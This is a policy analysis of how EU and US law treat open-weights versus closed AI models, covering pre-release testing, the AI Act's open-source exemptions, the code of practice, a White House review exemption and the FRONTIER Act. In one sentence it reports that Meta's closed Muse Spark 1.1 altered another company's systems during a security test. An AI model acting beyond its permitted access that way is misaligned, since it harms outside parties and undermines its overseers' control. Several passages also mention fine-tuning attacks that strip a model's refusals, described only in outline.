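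The steelmakers had replied that the law could have included large chemical plants, since 96 sites accounted for nearly 59 per cent of the industry's emissions. The Court answered that these figures were for whole sites, which might each contain several installations, so they did not prove that a few installations were responsible. The steelmakers also noted that the directive covered pulp and paper, which emitted less than non-ferrous metals did. The Court accepted that the legislature could draw its first boundaries industry by industry, but said the legislature had to review them at reasonable intervals. By the time of the judgment, the European Commission had proposed adding both chemicals and non-ferrous metals.

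Suppose a European law aimed to prevent severe harm from capable AI models but exempted models with open weights. A closed developer would be in the steelmakers' position. Open and closed models would probably count as comparable, since either kind can contribute to the harm, so the legislature would have to justify the exemption. It could fairly argue that monitoring duties achieve nothing when the developer can't see who uses the model, but that wouldn't justify exempting open models from tests before release.

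The number of models is a more promising justification, because Hugging Face hosts far too many for any regulator to examine. One could reply that only a few of them are dangerous enough to matter, which is very close to the argument about the 96 chemical sites. Judges following the reasoning in *Arcelor* might still let the exemption stand for the first few years. But the chemical and metal industries also emitted much less than steel, and a legislature would struggle to show that open models are much less dangerous than closed ones. Moonshot's open-weights Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models when it appeared, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

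The comparison is limited because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, whereas the damage an AI model does depends partly on how its developer releases it. An open-weights developer could therefore object to identical treatment, since the principle also forbids treating different situations identically. Judges also give legislatures wide discretion over complex economic choices, so a lawful rule can still be worse than the alternatives. The principle binds the European Union's legislature but does not bind the White House.

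### Amodei's proposal: the same tests above a threshold

Dario Amodei set out his position in a post that his company, Anthropic, published in July 2026 after critics accused the company of wanting to ban open models. He proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He writes approvingly of industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those built by start-ups and universities. He also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to it because AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten China too.

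This is mainly a proposal to apply the same threshold and the same tests to open and closed models. Amodei thinks open models may be riskier because their developers lose control of them, but he doesn't want the law to assume so. He thinks testing should determine whether they are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

That can happen only if testers do more than send the same questions to both models. In the invented example, the open and closed versions have the same weights, so testing the bare model would give the same results for both and miss the difference between 5 units and 60. To measure that difference, testers would have to examine each model as people will use it, the closed one behind its filters and the open one after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Amodei's equal tests would then need a common standard for judging the results, which is close to an equal limit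 on remaining risk.

Amodei's post doesn't specify what should happen to a model that does badly. MacCarthy, who also wants the same reviews for both kinds of model, argues that reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them. Testing also can't answer every question Amodei wants it to answer. He worries that capable models might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. A test can show how much a model would help the attacker, but not how long it would take to make and distribute a vaccine, which depends on factories and health services.

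Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. It didn't sign the industry letter supporting open weights, though Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies did. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Tests that included tampering would probably burden Anthropic's open competitors more than Anthropic itself. But the proposal would also impose a legal duty on Anthropic for its own models, which a company interested only in harming its rivals would have avoided.

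In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's proposal defensible in principle but notes that a rich lab can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. It favors solving this with a capability threshold and an exemption for smaller developers, provided that AI companies don't set the threshold alone. It adds that testing above a capability threshold is easier to justify in law than any rule that depends on openness, because regulators generally care more about foreseeable risk and capability than about licensing.

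### What Meta did with Muse Spark

MacCarthy argued that Meta should not test Muse Spark 1.2 less rigorously than version 1.1 just because it planned to publish the weights of 1.2. Version 1.1, which was closed, had altered another company's systems during a security test.

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. In August it had promised them "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model received additional safety training because its weights would be open, and that it met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) explains that the extra training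 was meant to make the model behave safely without the guardrails of Meta's own services. The licence forbids military uses and uses in critical infrastructure.

So Meta did test, and it adjusted its safeguards to the kind of release, much as a limit on remaining risk would encourage a developer to do. It had to adjust them because the closed versions had relied partly on measures outside the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the first version, credits both mitigations and deployment safeguards with bringing catastrophic risks down to acceptable levels. Meta attributed that version's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model.

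It is hard to judge from Meta's announcement whether the extra training made up for the missing guardrails. The announcement reports "strong safeguards" and refers readers to a model card for detailed results, but it doesn't mention testing a copy deliberately trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report came out, so no finding in the report could stop the release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also describes testing version 1.1 under an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, whereas the announcement for the open model refers to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. This may be little more than a new name, but outsiders shouldn't assume that the thresholds stayed the same.

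Meta wrote the thresholds, ran the evaluation and announced that the model had passed. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) points out that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's conduct is fairly good evidence that a large developer can test a model before publishing its weights. It is weaker evidence that developers will do so without a legal duty, since Meta is one company and was under close public scrutiny after the incident with version 1.1.

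The episode also shows a practical problem with exempting open models. Version 1.2 was a closed model in August, and a modified version of it was released as an open model in October. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released version 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights. If the law exempts open models, a regulator has to know whether a model is open before deciding whether its developer must test it, and the developer may not have decided yet. A developer could postpone the tests by promising to publish the weights later. If a model failed the tests as a closed product, its developer could release it again as an open model and be exempt.

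### Do identical rules treat different releases unequally?

A critic of equal rules can accept everything above and still object that identical treatment is unequal because open and closed releases differ. Oktenli's case for leaving open models out of federal tests relies partly on this objection. The critic is right about some duties. For example, a law that required every developer to monitor all its users would be unfair to developers of open models, who can't monitor people who run the models on their own computers.

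A difference between open and closed models can justify different treatment under a rule only if it is relevant to the rule's purpose. Developers of open models lack control over them after release, which is a reason for lighter monitoring duties but makes testing before release more important. This difference can therefore support lighter monitoring rules and stricter testing rules, but not a single exemption from all safety requirements.

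Özcan and colleagues use the differences between open and closed models to argue for stricter rules. They would let developers release a model openly only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They point out that one company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous. They also argue that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

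Part of this follows from an equal limit, without any special rule for open models. In the invented example, the open-weights developer must remove most of the dangerous ability to meet the limit of 10, while the closed developer can leave it in, because the same limit is harder to meet with fewer safeguards.

Irreversibility may seem to require something more, such as a lower limit for open releases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers' best estimate for two releases, one open and one closed, is 5 units of harm a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is 100. The closed provider would notice after a month and shut the model down, but the open release would continue. Over the first year the expected harm is

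$$\text{closed: } 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times \frac{100}{12} \approx 5.3, \qquad \text{open: } 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 100 = 14.5.$$

The two releases have the same best estimate, but only the closed one is under the limit of 10. A regulator who considers possible mistakes as well as the best estimate therefore already treats the open release more strictly. Also lowering the limit for open models would count irreversibility twice. That would make sense only if regulators knew that their estimates left out such mistakes, which may often be the case in practice.

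The equal limit doesn't settle what each developer has to prove before release. Under the rule that Özcan and colleagues propose, an open-weights developer with inconclusive evidence has to keep its model closed, while a closed developer with equally inconclusive evidence might be able to launch, watch what happens and withdraw the model if necessary. This difference seems defensible where the possible harm is catastrophic, because a closed provider can learn from a cautious launch and still limit the damage. For a model that can't do anything very dangerous, the stricter treatment of open weights would deprive users of a lot and protect almost nobody.

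Meta seems to accept that how a model is released matters. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Meta also has commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself.

### Why an exemption for less capable models is different

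Objecting to an exemption for open weights is consistent with supporting Amodei's proposal, which exempts some developers through a capability threshold. Models below the threshold could do little serious harm even without safeguards, so testing them would reveal little that matters. An exemption for open weights, by contrast, would cover all downloadable models, however dangerous, which have the fewest working safeguards.

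Exempting open weights from a limit on harm can block the less harmful release of a model and allow the more harmful one. Suppose, continuing with invented numbers, that a more powerful model would cause 300 units of harm without safeguards. With the same safeguards as before, a closed release leaves 15 units and an open release 180. Under a limit of 10 that exempts open weights, the developer may not sell access to the model through its own filtered service, but it may publish the weights for everybody. A capability exemption can't produce this result, because the model has the same abilities however the developer releases it.

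The capability exemption also addresses much of the complaint about unequal burdens. A 2-million-dollar set of tests would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar model and 40 per cent to the cost of a five-million-dollar one. A rule that covered everyone would therefore burden small teams most, and many of them publish their weights. Exempting weak models protects most of these teams without also exempting Meta or Alibaba.

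The exemption still needs care, because "small" can refer to the developer or to the model. A start-up with ten employees can fine-tune a very capable open model and publish the result, so an exemption for small companies could exempt a dangerous derivative. An exemption based on the model's measured ability would avoid this, but someone would have to test the model before knowing whether it was exempt. Legislators therefore tend to use a proxy known in advance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses the amount of computation used for training. Özcan and colleagues accept size as a rough proxy for ability, though they note that it is no longer a perfect one.

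A threshold can also be set too low, so that universities have to pay for tests of harmless models, or too high, so that it misses dangerous models, including closed ones. Legislators can correct either mistake by moving the threshold as the evidence improves. They can't adjust an exemption for openness in this way, because a model's weights are either available for download or not.

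## How does European Union law treat open-weights developers?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork. It reserves its heaviest safety duties for developers of models above a high capability threshold, and these duties apply whether or not the model is open-source.

The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single calculations such as one multiplication) to train it and it can generate language, images or video. Developers typically use about this much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, so many fairly small models count. Whoever puts a model on the EU market is legally its "provider". Uploading weights to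 a site such as Hugging Face counts as putting the model on the market, and the developer, not the site, becomes the provider.

### Which duties fall away

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

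Article 53(2) removes the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. Article 54(6) also exempts foreign developers of such models from appointing a representative in the EU (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu, run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute).

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open-source model | Open or closed model with systemic risk |
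|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The legislature explained in *Recital 104* of the preamble that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those subjects remain. It exempted open models from other duties on the reasoning that they are already transparent.

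That reasoning works well for the second duty, because a developer must publish usage information to qualify for the exemption, and companies that build on the model can read it there. It works less well for the first, because someone who downloads the weights can run new tests but can't learn from them how the developer tested the model or what the results were. The Commission also justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and economic growth. That is probably the better argument for exempting small models that can't do much harm.

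### Where the exemption ends

The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk. The act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

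Since nobody can read this off a model directly, the law uses training computation as a proxy. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the line at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047. Above it, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter and token, a model with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, crosses the line at

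$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 55 \times 10^{9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{13}$$

tokens, or about 30 trillion. The provider can try to show that its model doesn't present systemic risk after all. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The way the Commission counts computation leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a huge model, keeps it private, and distils it into a smaller one that it publishes. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the developer must count the computation it spent generating private training text with the large model, but not the computation spent training the large model. The smaller model could therefore have much of the large model's ability and still stay below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, but this might happen only after people had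 downloaded it.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety worry instead that the extra duties will apply to too many models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they write that they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, and want the Commission to update the threshold so that it again covers only the most advanced models.

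That would spare many harmless models, but a definition tied to the frontier is awkward for open weights, because a model can fall behind the frontier and remain just as dangerous. Publishing its weights adds little marginal risk if better models can also be downloaded. But if all the better models are closed, it may still be the most dangerous model that a criminal can run unsupervised, and a threshold that rises with the best closed models could miss it.

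### The duties open and closed models share

Recital 104 states that an open-source licence "should not be considered to be a sufficient reason" for escaping the law's obligations once a model presents systemic risk. Its provider then has all the duties in Article 53, plus the following ones from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail.
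- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including those that arise from how others use the model.
- Track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Protect the model and the machines that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

An open-weights developer can largely meet all four duties in Article 55, because the article doesn't require developers to monitor every user or be able to switch off every copy of a model. The duty to mitigate risks is the hardest to meet, but it is closer to a duty to make appropriate efforts than a duty to achieve a particular result.

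The legislature did consider the difficulty that the argument for exemption relies on. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computation threshold, or of learning that it will cross. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they can often know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* explains that early information is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release.

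Oktenli starts from almost the same observation and concludes that the government should leave open models out of its tests. The European legislature concluded that supervisors should be told about open models before release, while the developer can still make changes. It didn't go as far as Özcan and colleagues would, since open and closed models have the same deadline and a recital creates no duty by itself. But the recital gives the AI Office a reason to look at planned open releases first.

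### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemption from documentation requirements, a developer must publish the model's weights and release it under a "free and open-source licence". The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain what such a licence must allow. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

To qualify for the exemption from documentation duties, an open-weights developer must use a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution, or requires companies above a certain number of monthly users to get separate permission. Open-weights developers who use such a licence have the same documentation duties as developers of closed models.

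The guidelines allow a licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. This is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Meta, for example, could try to defend its ban on using Muse Spark Open in critical infrastructure as a safety restriction. But if the model presents systemic risk, Meta has the same duties whatever the licence says.

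The developer also can't demand payment. The Commission counts as payment charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own site with advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. Optional paid services are allowed. Amazon's charges for running Ergo on Bedrock would therefore not disqualify the model from the exemption, because people can download the weights for free, but its acceptable use policy might.

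These conditions make sense for a rule meant to reward sharing, but they have little to do with how dangerous a model is, because giving a model away does not make it safer.

### Who answers for a modified model

People who fine-tune an open model usually don't become providers. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

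Hardly anyone crosses that line. Consider a model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train and has 55 billion active parameters. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack on filtered models, takes

$$6 \times 55 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 10^{8} \approx 10^{20}$$

operations, more than 30,000 times too few. The Commission itself expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

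The high threshold for becoming a provider protects a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes, and those who modify a model enough to become providers need to document only their own changes. But, as in SB 1047, the threshold also exempts nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals.

A developer outside Europe can also pass on its duties by clearly excluding the EU from the places where people may distribute and use its model. If a company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the provider, although it may know little about how the developer trained and tested the model. The exclusion is a legal condition, so it doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the model.

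### How the code of practice adjusts for open releases

Article 55 does not specify what counts as adequate evaluation or mitigation. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the details, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote its safety chapter.

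A signatory to the code writes a safety framework that divides risks into tiers and states how much risk it considers acceptable. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Before release, it identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. This process resembles the equal limit on residual risk described in the previous section, except that each company proposes its own limit. Two developers could both follow the code and release models with very different risks, although each must justify its criteria and give the AI Office its full framework.

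The code calls for safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, and what counts as sufficient depends on how the developer will release the model. Refusal behavior that disappears after a few hundred training steps may be enough when the provider controls all fine-tuning, but it is hard to call sufficient in a downloadable model. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

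Samwald and colleagues also want providers to get credit for reaching equal or better safety by more efficient means. An open-weights developer could argue, for example, that removing dangerous biology from the training data does as much for safety as a closed provider's filters, but it would have to demonstrate this.

Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, according to the copy of the code at cop-reader.pages.dev. A signatory that plans an open release must therefore guard the weights during testing, when it may not yet know how dangerous the model is.

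According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is based on marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It also helps closed developers, since every closed model weaker than Kimi K3 became a candidate for the exemption when Moonshot published K3. The comparison is harder for a model that is worse than the best open model at most tasks but better at biology, and an overall ranking would be the wrong basis for exempting it.

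### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Mistral, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among its signatories in September 2026. All of them release open weights, though most also sell closed models. Smaller developers such as Black Forest Labs and Pleias were also listed. xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the code of "overreach".

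Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was heading in the wrong direction (Kroet, 2025). Meta had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but so did Mistral and Amazon, which signed. Nvidia is also absent from the Commission's list of signatories, as are all Chinese companies, including the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Some open-weights developers have therefore signed the code, but the most prominent group has not.

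Refusing to sign the code doesn't remove any legal duty. A provider that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and it may get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The advantages of signing matter more to companies that do a lot of business in Europe than to a laboratory whose only connection with the EU is a file that Europeans can download.

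### Enforcement powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks and order a recall. Under the guidelines, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 15 million euros for any company with a turnover below 500 million.

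Most of these powers work about as well for an open model as for a closed one. The AI Office can download the weights without the developer's help. The exception is a recall, which can't remove copies already downloaded. A European recall order would mainly make an open model harder to find and riskier for companies to use.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission doesn't require them to retrain it. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 qualify for this deadline. Meta published Muse Spark Open after the cutoff, in October 2026, so its duties for that model began as soon as the model reached the EU market.

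The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act but left the rules described here largely unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the open-source exemption in Article 53 or to the threshold in Article 51. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office as the main changes.

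The National Law Review gives the later dates as December 2027 and August 2028. It reports that the new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The prohibitions can affect open releases because the act's separate exemption for open-source AI systems (finished applications rather than models) doesn't cover prohibited practices.

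### Two other European laws on free software

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products that contain software, places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards". These are organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software which others use commercially. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. Unlike a manufacturer, it doesn't face administrative fines. The Act's main duties apply from December 2027.

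The steward has duties suited to what it controls, and the manufacturer that puts the software into a product has the remaining duties. Buytaert's proposal for AI models divides responsibility in a similar way. But the comparison doesn't support lighter duties for a company that publishes a very capable model as part of its business, because legislators created the lighter category for organisations that support software without selling it as manufacturers do.

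The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, to compensate people harmed by defective products. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer's free model goes into a medical device and a defect in the model injures a patient, the directive lets the patient claim against the device maker but not against the volunteer.

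A company such as Mistral would find it harder to use the directive's exclusion for non-commercial supply, since it publishes weights partly to win customers for its paid services. The exclusion depends on whether the supply was commercial and, unlike the AI Act's open-source exemption, does not end when a model poses systemic risk. A non-commercial group that published a very dangerous model could therefore be subject to every duty in Article 55 of the AI Act but not be liable under the directive to the people the model harmed.

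## How do United States laws and policies treat open-weights developers?

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test AI models for catastrophic risks before release. The White House's August 2026 exemption for open-weights models therefore applied only to a voluntary review. The binding rules on the most capable models come from the states. California and New York choose which developers to cover based on computing power and revenue, regardless of whether they release the weights. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would do the same.

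### From monitoring to an exemption

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had requested the report in a 2023 executive order. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against set thresholds, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to weights.

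This advice to keep watching depended on somebody continuing to test new models. Officials can download open weights and test them after release, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but by then it is too late to restrict access to them.

The first federal exemption came in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards and so had geostrategic value. It let developers decide whether to release their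 models openly.

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI security on 2 June 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to The Straits Times, the review concentrates on hacking, and the work sped up after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities.

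Officials described the framework to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Reuters reported that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI were invited, according to *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. All five had a commercial stake in which models the review would cover.

### American models, Chinese models or both?

Journalists relied on unnamed sources for what officials said at the meeting, and their accounts differ. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, Wall Street Journal) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describe an exemption for open models made by American companies. *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, NDTV Profit's reproduction of a Bloomberg report, is about models from Chinese companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt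 lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, POLITICO) describes the exemption without mentioning nationality.

These accounts are probably compatible. China's state news agency reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) that the framework requests only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. If that is right, the review excludes all open models, American or Chinese, as well as closed Chinese models. The reporters may have emphasised different consequences of the same rule. Hess reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders could not read it to check.

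The White House had no immediate comment on Bloomberg's report. Around the same time, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he thought had a "tremendous role". That is a reason to favour open models, but it doesn't explain why a voluntary test would hurt them. Another possible reason is that open models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, did not yet match the most advanced abilities of the top American models.

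If open models are exempt because they are less capable, the exemption adds very little, because the framework already leaves out models below its threshold. It matters only when an open model crosses that threshold. 新华网 reports that officials might review open models despite the exemption if their abilities jumped. But without a review before release, officials may learn of the jump only after the weights are public.

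The exemption also removes some informal pressure to take part in the voluntary review. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards, so closed developers have a reason to participate. The pressure was already uneven, since Ramkumar's sources thought companies such as Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit even their closed models.

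Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the administration had explained the framework to a few companies but not to the public, according to 聯合新聞網. The group was objecting more to secrecy than to the exemption. A Japanese trade column, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), called the officials' line "strange" in its headline. MacCarthy attacked the exemption itself, while Oktenli defended it, arguing that developers lose control of published models.

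It is unclear whether the exemption remained in effect after six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. The accord covers companies' internal controls and outside auditors, while the government tests come from the June order. All the signatories except Anthropic have published the weights of at least some models, so auditors could examine how those companies decide on open releases. But an audit of a company's controls does not replace a government test of a particular model. In mid-November, MeriTalk still described new legislation as going beyond the order's voluntary approach, and did not mention open weights.

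### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework for the most advanced models. The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

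The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and places more duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
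| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above 50 million dollars and spent at least 1 billion on AI in the past 36 months | Also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above 5 billion dollars and at least 10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its risk controls at least every six months |

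Publishing weights triggers these duties in two ways. First, the bill defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which includes putting the weights on Hugging Face. Second, it lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If this rule had applied to Muse Spark 1.2, Meta would have needed a new report to publish the weights, even if it had already reported on the closed version.

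Very large developers would face a different standard from the equal limit on remaining risk discussed earlier. Outside assessors would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The open release in the earlier hypothetical example, which left 60 units of expected harm, would pass if assessors put its benefits at 61. Open-weights developers could then argue that wide access justifies more risk, though the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

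Most open models probably fall below the computing threshold, so they would avoid the requirements without an exemption. The threshold is ten times the European Union's, so a model like Amazon's Ergo would reach it only after training on about 300 trillion tokens of text. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the requirements to smaller models if they became dangerous.

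The text is less clear about people who fine-tune a model that is above the threshold. The computing power count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, a student who briefly fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model has made another frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. But the bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model using more computing power than the threshold, and the student used almost none. A court would probably not make the student publish a risk report, but clearer drafting would settle the question.

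Another odd result is that incident reporting could create more paperwork for developers who choose more cautious licences. The incidents a developer must report include unauthorised modification of a model's weights. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify a model, so somebody who trained away the refusals of a model released under it would not have caused an incident of this kind. A developer whose licence forbade such changes might have to report them.

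### Emergency orders and copies in other people's hands

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the release of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. An order could apply to a particular channel of access, so the Secretary could forbid a company to publish a model's weights but let it keep offering the model through its API.

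Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to versions anyone had made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model. It would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act in concert with them. A stranger running a modified copy at home would therefore have a covered model but wouldn't be bound by the order. If Hugging Face kept offering the file after learning of the order, a court might find that it was acting in concert with the developer, but the text doesn't settle this.

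Violating an order could cost up to 10 million dollars per violation per day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties could stop a large company from publishing a model, but they can't remove existing copies any more than a European recall order can. The orders are therefore useful for open weights mainly if somebody finds the danger before release, but the bill requires a licensed outside assessment only from the very largest developers.

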